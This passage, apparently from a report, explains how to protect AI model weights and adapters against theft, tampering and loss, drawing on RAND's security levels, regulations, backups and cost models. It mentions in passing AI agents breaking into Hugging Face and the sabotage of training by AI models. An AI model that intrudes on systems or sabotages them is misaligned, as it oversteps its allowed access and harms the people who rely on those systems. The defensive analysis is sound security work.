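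The standard requires ("shall") an inventory of assets and their dependencies, and a tested recovery plan. It only recommends ("should") that organisations running AI systems be able to restore a known good state. A developer could therefore meet the requirements without being sure that it can return to its last good checkpoint. The requirement to publish hashes doesn't cover internal checkpoints, so a developer that does only what the standard requires may not notice if somebody alters one.

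Developers must also dispose of data and models securely. They must delete the "applicable data and configuration details" when they retire a model. The requirement doesn't explicitly include weights, although the heading covers both models and data.

### NIST's unfinished overlays

American agencies choose their protections from a NIST catalogue called SP 800-53, which overlays adapt to particular technologies. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025) describes a project to write several overlays for AI. It mentions training data, test data, weights and configuration settings together as components, and covers confidentiality, integrity and availability.

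The project began as COSAiS, short for Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems. NIST renamed it COSIS in October 2026, after an executive order required agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Documents published before then keep their old names.

The fullest text so far is NIST (2026), a discussion outline from January. It covers predictive AI, such as systems that forecast when machines will need repair or screen job applicants. It assumes that the system's overall level is moderate and that the organisation already has the matching protections in place. NIST says it will revisit this assumption. If the assumption remains, the developer and the hospital in the examples above, both rated high, would have to add protections of their own.

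The outline proposes restricting automated accounts to the particular datasets and model files they need. It also adds a measure, missing from the moderate set, against exfiltration (the unauthorised transfer of data out of a system). It suggests that exfiltration may do less harm during development and training than after deployment. This is plausible for a tool that screens job applicants, but a frontier developer's weights are especially valuable to a thief just before release.

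The drafts are behind schedule. NIST first aimed to publish one early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, then moved the date to between April and June 2026 in its January outline. When NIST updated the project's website on 20 October 2026, the outline was still the latest text listed there. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027. The volume for AI developers comes after those on predictive and generative AI, and the one on AI agents comes last.

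Developers can already use SP 800-218A, a NIST publication on secure software development for generative AI and for powerful models with both civilian and military uses. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, it identifies "critical-for-security model artifacts" and good practices for securing them. The phrase refers to model files that are important to security, so a cheap adapter could qualify while an expensive but obsolete checkpoint might not. NIST intends to link these artifacts and practices to the protections in SP 800-53, if it has the resources.

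### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly the most capable models on the market. Providers can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice, or show compliance by other means, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the duties.

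Signatories to the security chapter agree to protect their models against unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft. The duty begins during development and lasts until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them. The chairs who drafted the chapter assumed that it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which also contains the full text.

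A chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) counts fine-tuned versions as versions of the model. It seems to cover intermediate checkpoints too, because it calls for a register of every device and location where a company stores an unreleased model's parameters.

But the duty does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model. If the best closed models are less than a year ahead of open-weight ones, as Bengio and colleagues estimate, many models will lose this protection within about a year. The exemption makes sense for public safety, since a thief could download a better model anyway. It does not account for other information the files might reveal, such as private training data or an unpublished technique.

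The exemption compares individual model versions, so it could also cover an early checkpoint of a frontier model. That checkpoint might perform worse than a free model but still save a thief weeks of training.

Each signatory decides which attackers it must withstand, but these must include insiders and a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. This minimum is modest, since the stolen weights in an earlier example were worth up to $60 million to a thief, who could afford to spend far more than €1 million. Signatories must also consider other attackers they expect, so the developer of a leading model could not reasonably stop at the minimum.

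The chapter calls for signatories to explain how far their measures match guidance such as RAND's 2024 study, and like that study, it emphasizes theft. It covers tampering more briefly, mainly by having companies check training data for signs of it and guard against sabotage by insiders, including AI models. It sets no objective for backing up weights or restoring lost ones. That is reasonable for protecting the public, since a deleted model can't harm anyone, but owners have to plan for loss themselves.

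The chapter requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the exfiltration of weights, within five days of learning that their model was involved, so thefts they never detect go unreported.

### California and the Pentagon

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, places its main duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to BillTrack50. They must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) summarises this as protection from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties", so the law covers tampering as well as theft. Developers must update the framework at least once a year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025).

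"Unreleased" weights would naturally include checkpoints. Mayer Brown reports that a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model needs its own transparency report. But the law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Kaplan says most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer, so the law may leave out some very capable models.

California requires developers to report unauthorised access to model weights, or their modification or exfiltration, only if it results in death or bodily injury, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). If a rival stole a model and used it to win customers, a signatory of the European code would have to report the theft, but California law would not require a report.

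The two rules differ on reporting, but both aim to protect the public. According to a California State Assembly analysis of SB 53, a fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage. The commercial loss from a theft is therefore a matter for the developer and, if it sues, for trade-secret law.

The US defence authorization act for 2026 instead sets security requirements through procurement. Section 1513 requires the Department of Defense to write a framework for the cybersecurity and physical security of the AI it buys. According to Ferraro, Growley and colleagues (2026), lawyers who advise on the rules, the department must then build this framework into its contracting rules, which will bind companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for it. The department must also weigh the cost of the requirements against their benefits, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section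 1513* (2025), a summary in a database of AI laws.

Section 1512 calls for a security policy for the department's own use of AI, covering risks that include data poisoning, counterfeit parts and unauthorised access, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The policy was due within 180 days of the act, or by mid-June 2026. Data poisoning and counterfeit parts can both corrupt a system, so this list puts more emphasis on tampering than the European code does.

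| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | US defence act, sections 1512 and 1513 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Signatories that provide the most capable general-purpose models | Mainly frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The Department of Defense and its AI contractors |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Apparently, unless weaker than an open-weight model | Probably, as unreleased weights | Depends on the department's framework |
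| Fine-tuned versions | Yes, with the same exception | Yes, if unreleased or substantially modified | Depends on the department's framework |
| Theft | Yes | Yes, but reportable only after death or injury | Yes, as unauthorised access |
| Tampering | Briefly, mainly through training data | Yes | Yes, including data poisoning |
| Loss | No objective for backups | Only if deletion counts as modification | Depends on the department's framework |

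None of the three applies to the hospital unless it works for the Department of Defense. Its legal duties come mainly from privacy law, which protects the patients' records regardless of the adapter's value.

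## How does the ranking change a security plan?

Keeping few copies of a file and letting few people read it protects it from theft but makes it harder to recover, because recovery requires spare copies and people who know how to restore them. An owner therefore cannot maximize both protections for its highest-ranked asset. It has to decide for each copy whether theft or loss would do more harm, and a frontier developer with unreleased weights will decide differently from a hospital whose doctors use an adapter.

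### Every copy and what it depends on

The inventory needs a separate entry for each copy, since identical files can face very different risks. RAND names five environments where a developer has to protect weights: training, research, the company's own use of the model, the public service, and sites where another organisation runs the model.

The owner should search for copies that nobody meant to keep. A researcher may have put a checkpoint on another server for an experiment and left it there. The search should include old optimizer files, since they also contain the weights. At its second security level, RAND accepts that untracked copies may exist, but expects the owner either to block improper copying or to search the network regularly. Searching by hash finds only exact copies. Converting a model to another format changes its hash, so the owner should also look for unusually large files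 and common model formats.

Evaluation copies are easy to forget because they leave the team that made the model. The leak of Mistral's model came from a customer with early access. RAND's third level bars outside services from the weights, so outside testers would have to work through an interface on the developer's own servers. OpenAI plans to recommend security controls to its outside testing partners for riskier tests of its Astra model. Recommendations may not be binding, so a developer that hands over a copy should write the controls and a deletion date into the contract.

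Adapters may be stored on shared hubs such as Hugging Face, where one wrong setting can make a private adapter public. Because Hugging Face has been broken into, the entry for a copy stored there should list who can change it as well as who can read it. Adapters may also be in e-mail and on laptops, where nobody would look for a frontier model.

Each entry should also record what the file needs to work: the exact base model, the software that loads it, the training settings and, if the file is encrypted, the key. The hospital should keep its own copy of the public base model in case it disappears from the hub. RAND's separate list of controls includes a central inventory of models in production. Such an inventory would leave out old checkpoints and evaluation copies, which probably get less attention than the copy serving customers.

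### RAND's five security levels

Once the owner has graded each entry for theft, tampering and loss, it has to decide which thieves it wants to stop. RAND's levels can guide that choice for secrecy. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access lists, logs, a second proof of identity at login |
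| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, keys in a key-management system, searches for stray copies |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Narrow interfaces, approval by several people, two independent layers of defence |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Physically separate storage, limits on outgoing data built into hardware, four layers |
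| 5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | A completely isolated network or tamper-resistant modules, eight layers |

A layer is independent if it should hold even after every other layer has failed. RAND recommends more independent layers at the higher levels because states may know of many software flaws unknown to the defender.

RAND generally advises finishing one security level before paying for the next, because costs rise steeply. An owner in a hurry may have to start some advanced measures early, since rebuilding a data centre can take years. Some of RAND's experts thought level 3 would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the strongest states.

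Level 2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. An organisation that can afford only level 2 should therefore add a few measures from level 3, such as approval by two people.

The levels also measure only protection against theft. The hospital's greatest fear is a changed file, so it would gain little by moving from level 2 to level 4. Some safeguards help against both theft and tampering. At level 3, at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and level 4 adds a delay of about 24 hours so that others can see the change and object. These rules make it harder for one employee, or someone using one stolen account, to copy or alter a model.

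### Fewer copies and fewer readers

At level 3, the owner keeps its weights in a few centrally managed places, and researchers cannot make further copies for convenience. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each new full copy. RAND would let at most 20 people make copies and at most 50 work directly with the weights on an isolated network.

Everyone else works through an interface that makes copying difficult. RAND describes three kinds:

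- **Fixed functions.** The interface accepts text and returns the model's answer, or performs a few approved operations for fine-tuning. Reviewers have to check that repeated use cannot reveal the weights bit by bit.
- **Free use with limited output.** Researchers run any code they like on a protected server, but only a little data can leave it.
- **An isolated room.** Researchers work with the weights freely on machines without outside connections, and guards keep storage devices out.

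Much of the popular software for debugging models and studying their internals needs to read all the weights, so it meets none of these conditions. Narrow interfaces therefore slow research. A developer might accept that delay for its best unreleased model but not for last year's.

RAND's example limit for the server with limited output is 400 kilobytes an hour, or 3.5 GB a year, which is less than 0.2 per cent of a 2 TB model. A 0.4 GB adapter could be copied out over the same connection in about six weeks, so the limit protects a frontier developer far more than it protects the hospital.

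*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., January 2026) showed that compression weakens the protection that large file size gives model weights. RAND had already advised setting limits as if the weights were at most a tenth of their actual size.

At level 4, the hardware limits the total amount of data that can leave a protected site, for example to 5 per cent of the weights' size per year. Such a limit could interfere with ordinary business. If the weights take up 2 TB, a site could send its users 100 GB a year, or about 25 billion tokens at 4 bytes per token. At $15 per million tokens, that is worth about $375,000. The developer from the earlier example, with revenue of $30 million a month, would need nearly 1,000 such sites, each with its own copy of the weights. A limit this strict suits a model in research much better than one with millions of users.

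Confidential computing could protect the copies of the weights that have to serve the public. The owner encrypts the stored weights, and the processor decrypts them only inside its shielded area. RAND recommends that the key be created in that area and never leave it. The area should run only code that the owner has checked and signed, and that code should return only the model's answers.

Current products fall short of this. According to *CloakLM*, they control access to a graphics processor's memory but do not encrypt its contents, so someone with physical access to the hardware might still read the weights. Every connected machine also has to support the technique. It slows answers by roughly 10 to 20 per cent, and most services run without it. If the developer in the example had to rent that much more computing to maintain its speed, its monthly running costs of $20 million would rise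 by $2 million to $4 million, a large part of its $10 million profit.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they do

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, lists measures that resemble RAND's second and third levels. OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights, monitors them continuously, logs access in detail and requires more than one person's approval. Authorised staff reach the weights through rate-limited interfaces. Models run in isolated environments with outgoing connections restricted by default, and outside assessors test the controls. The list does not mention RAND's levels, the number of people with access or the amount of data that can leave.

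A published control can still fail. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face within two months of the framework's date. The measures may also change, since OpenAI was rewriting its main security document in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Anthropic promises to maintain or improve a set of protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which is not the same as RAND's level 3. It introduced them in 2025, partly to stop people from obtaining model weights illicitly (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). They include limits on outgoing traffic, according to *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025). The plans Anthropic published in October 2024 also included temporary access approved by several people, research tools that do not expose the weights, and fake weights as bait for intruders.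 In May 2025 the company excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard covers, which seems to make the standard narrower than RAND's level 3.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends security roughly at RAND's level 4 for the whole industry once models pass certain thresholds, such as being able to stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic says it cannot commit to this recommendation on its own because developers with weaker protections might overtake it.

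Anthropic's security goals show how hard the top security levels are to reach in practice. In May 2026, the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype to find out how much they would reduce productivity, though the prototype lacked the matching physical security. It plans to run some models in isolated environments soon. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, it had also considered studying whether confidential computing could cover all its model research, but chose two other projects in April.

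The two companies disclose much more about preventing theft than about recovering from loss. OpenAI's list of measures, which it says is incomplete, includes no backups. Anthropic says it aims to prevent "theft, sabotage and/or manipulation" of its models, but it does not publish some of its goals, to avoid helping attackers. Outsiders so far cannot tell from these disclosures how well either company could restore a lost model.

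### Is this still the same model?

An intruder who can change a weights file can often replace the hash stored beside it. A digital signature makes that replacement detectable. The owner produces the signature from the hash and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The secret key should be kept on a separate device, out of reach of the people and programs that can edit the weights.

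A developer can sign each checkpoint it intends to keep and set its servers to load only signed files. When somebody converts a model to another format, the developer should sign the new file after it passes the tests. An adapter's signed record should include the hash of its base model, so that nobody can pair the adapter with the wrong base model by accident.

The software around a model can change its behaviour while the weights stay the same. RAND recommends keeping a "gold image", a read-only reference copy of the software that protects the weights, and regularly comparing it with the software in use. RAND proposed this mainly for secrecy but notes that an owner could extend it to the rest of the system.

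A check at loading time also misses changes made afterwards. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether a running model's answers come from a particular set of weights. While developing it, the company began signing all the tokens that pass between its internal systems, and the signing has caught one rare, harmless fault.

None of these checks can show that the original training was clean, so the owner also needs to test how the model behaves. The hospital could keep a private set of invented patients with known correct doses and run every new version of its adapter on them. An attacker who does not know the test cases would find it harder to change other answers while keeping those correct.

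### Backups that work when needed

An intruder with an administrator's account may delete the backups along with the original. Write-once storage prevents this by blocking all changes and deletions until a date the owner chose in advance. It would also have saved the Apertus data from the automatic clean-up.

Write-once storage preserves corrupted checkpoints as well as good ones, so the owner needs backups from several dates, covering a longer period than corruption is likely to go unnoticed.

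The only way to find out whether a backup works is to restore it. Somebody who did not make the backup should fetch it, decrypt it, check the signature and load it on clean machines with the saved software. They should then run a fixed set of tests and compare the scores with the original model's. For a full training checkpoint, they should also continue training for a few hundred steps and check whether the error matches the original training log. A trial restore may reveal that one of the 64 pieces is missing, or that the only person who knows the password has left.

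The rehearsal also shows how long recovery takes. For a developer that earns $1 million a day from a model, cutting recovery from three days to one would save $2 million per incident. The hospital can manage for several days without its adapter, but doctors should not use a restored copy until it has passed the dose tests.

### Every backup is another copy to steal

Backups make theft easier unless the owner protects them as strongly as the original. RAND's list of controls nonetheless recommends regular backups and says they help prevent theft. A worked example shows how many copies are worth having.

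Suppose that each copy has a 2 per cent chance of being destroyed and a 0.5 per cent chance of being stolen in a year, and that these events are independent. Replacing the model would cost $177 million, as in the earlier example where the owner lost only the weights, and a theft would cost the owner $32 million in profit.

| Copies | Expected yearly cost of losing them all | Expected yearly cost of theft | Total |
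|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.54 million | $0.16 million | $3.70 million |
| 2 | $0.07 million | $0.32 million | $0.39 million |
| 3 | Less than $0.01 million | $0.48 million | $0.48 million |

The second copy is clearly worthwhile, but the third increases the risk of theft more than it reduces the risk of loss. In practice, the copies are not fully independent, because one administrator's account may control them all. In that case, moving the second copy to a separate system with different administrators would do more good than making a third.

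If a theft would also harm the public, keeping a second copy can raise the expected cost. If the total harm were $1 billion, the expected yearly cost would be $8.5 million with one copy and $10.1 million with two. A well-protected backup can still be worth having, even for a dangerous model. If the owner encrypted the second copy and kept it offline, cutting its chance of theft to 0.05 per cent, the expected yearly cost with two copies would fall to $5.6 million.

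Limits on outgoing data further complicate backups. A single backup would take 20 years over a connection that lets out 5 per cent of the weights' size per year. The developer therefore needs a separate, approved route for full copies, but no executive can approve every checkpoint in a run that saves one every 19 minutes. It would make sense to keep the frequent checkpoints inside the protected site and send out only a few, such as one at the end of each training stage. The developer would then lose more work if the whole site burned down, but would have far fewer copies to guard.

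### Losing the key

An encrypted backup is useless to anyone without the key, including an owner who has lost every copy of it. RAND's highest security level forbids any means of recovering lost keys, because a thief could use it too. That rule makes sense for a study of theft, but in the example a forgotten password could make the weights unrecoverable, a loss of $177 million.

An owner below that level can split the key among five people so that any three can reconstruct it. If each person has a 2 per cent chance of losing their part in a year, the chance that three or more lose theirs is less than 0.01 per cent. A thief would need parts from three people. The holders should work in different places and take part in the restore rehearsals, since a part that nobody has tried may not work. A developer aiming for RAND's top level should keep everything it would need to train the model again,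 because that level might rule out even this arrangement.

### How much is protection worth?

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, two professors at the University of Maryland, worked out a limit on sensible security spending in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). They start from the expected loss, which is the harm from a breach multiplied by its chance. For an asset worth $50 million with a 4 per cent chance of total loss in a year, it comes to:

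$50 million × 4% = $2 million

Gordon and Loeb assumed that spending more always lowers the risk, but that each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. For two broad families of formulas with these properties, they found that the best amount to spend never exceeds about 37 per cent (1/e) of the expected loss. The limit for this asset is therefore about $740,000 a year.

A simple case shows where the number comes from. Suppose each dollar removes the same fraction k of the risk that remains. With an expected loss of L, an owner that spends z has a total cost of:

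z + L × e<sup>−kz</sup>

The cost is lowest when the last dollar spent avoids exactly one dollar of loss. This happens at z = ln(kL) ÷ k, where ln is the natural logarithm and kL is the expected loss that the first dollar avoids. As a share of L, the best spending is ln(kL) ÷ (kL), which is never more than 1/e.

| Expected loss avoided by the first dollar | Best yearly spending | Yearly chance of loss afterwards |
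|---|---|---|
| $1 or less | Nothing | 4% |
| $1.50 | $540,000 | 2.7% |
| $2.72 | $740,000 | 1.5% |
| $10 | $460,000 | 0.4% |
| $100 | $92,000 | 0.04% |

The limit is the most worth spending on security. The right budget may be lower, either because a little spending already gives strong protection or because the security measures hardly work and the money is better spent elsewhere.

The 37 per cent rule can fail when a measure works only as a whole. Suppose an isolated network costs $1.5 million a year and removes 90 per cent of the risk, but half a network removes none. The full network would avoid $1.8 million of a $2 million expected loss, so the owner should buy it, even though it costs 75 per cent of that loss. Some of RAND's higher-level measures may also work only as a whole, because a thief needs only one unguarded route.

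The rule also requires a realistic estimate of the loss. A theft may destroy only part of an asset's value, and the value at risk shrinks as the model nears the end of its useful life. The 4 per cent figure is a guess too, since hardly any weight thefts are public, and doubling it would double the limit.

Even so, the calculation shows why companies may not adopt the higher levels. RAND's level 3 calls for a security team of at least two dozen people. At $500,000 each, they would cost $12 million a year, about 16 times the limit for this one asset. Only a large developer can spread that cost over many models and other secrets.

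### Harm that the owner does not pay for

The owner's $2 million includes its own lost profit but not the harm that a stolen model could do to other people. Suppose a theft would cause the public $500 million of harm on average. At a 4 per cent chance of theft, this adds $20 million a year to the expected loss and raises the 37 per cent limit from $740,000 to about $8.1 million. An owner interested only in profit would still stop spending at $740,000, because it would pay for all the extra security while the public got most of the benefit.

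Laws can close part of the gap by making the owner liable or by requiring a minimum level of protection. Governments can also pay, and Gekker and colleagues call for public investment in security measures that individual companies cannot justify commercially. Confidential computing for a popular model could be one such measure, given what it might cost the developer in the example.

A hospital has a similar problem on a smaller scale, because if an altered adapter harms a patient, compensation may not cover everything the patient and their family lose. The hospital should count the full harm when it grades the adapter's integrity, whatever its insurer would pay.

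### When the file is no longer worth guarding

Each inventory entry should have a review date based on how quickly the model is likely to lose value. At the review, the owner asks whether an open-weight model now does the same job, and whether the file could still reveal private data or an unpublished technique. A developer can lower the class of an overtaken model if it contains no such secrets and has no dangerous ability that public models lack.

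Deleting a file that nobody needs is safer than moving it to a lower security class. Destroying the encryption key makes every copy encrypted with it unreadable at once, including any that the owner has forgotten or cannot reach. This works only if no unencrypted copy exists and nobody has kept a spare key. Each model should have its own key, because destroying a shared key could make files the owner still needs unreadable.

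Write-once storage can keep a sensitive file after it stops being useful. If the hospital locks a backup of the adapter for seven years but the adapter is useful for only one, the hospital has to guard patients' details for six extra years. The lock should last no longer than the file's expected use.

Some old files have uses that are easy to overlook. If a patient received the wrong dose, investigators may need the exact adapter that drafted the letter. A court may order a developer to keep a model during a lawsuit. In such cases, the owner can take the file off its servers, remove everyone's routine access and keep one encrypted copy in its original class.

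### A plan for the developer and a plan for the hospital

The table applies these steps to the developer's unreleased weights, where secrecy comes first, and to the hospital's adapter, where integrity does.

| Step | Frontier developer | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| List | Search for stray checkpoints, optimizer files, converted models and testers' copies | Find adapters on hubs, laptops and in e-mail, and save the exact base model |
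| Choose attackers | Prepare for states, with level 4 as the aim | Level 2, with approval by two people for any change |
| Cut access | Narrow interfaces, strict limits on outgoing data, no copies for outside testers | Private storage, and access only for the team that maintains the adapter |
| Check integrity | Sign the tested file and load only that file at launch | Check the signature at every start, and test doses after every update |
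| Recover | One encrypted backup offline, with a divided key and regular rehearsals | One encrypted backup, the training settings, and a way to work without the adapter |
| Retire | Review within months, and delete unneeded checkpoints | Delete when use ends, unless an investigation may need the file |

The developer should probably spend its first extra $100,000 on finding forgotten copies and removing direct access to the weights. Both steps cost much less than an isolated network, which a single forgotten copy could make useless. The developer should give integrity higher priority as the launch approaches.

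The hospital has much less to spend. Suppose tampering would cause $5 million of harm and a leak of patients' details would cause $1 million, and each has a 1 per cent chance of happening in a year. The expected annual losses are $50,000 and $10,000, so the spending limits are about $18,000 for integrity and $3,700 for secrecy. Signing the adapter costs almost nothing, so most of the money should go into building the dose tests and having a pharmacist review the results.

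The hospital's cheapest safeguard is to have doctors compare every dose in a letter with the prescription before signing. They can then catch wrong doses caused by an altered adapter, even if the software misses them. This check weakens if doctors come to trust the letters and stop reading them, so the hospital should occasionally put a wrong dose in a practice letter and see who notices.
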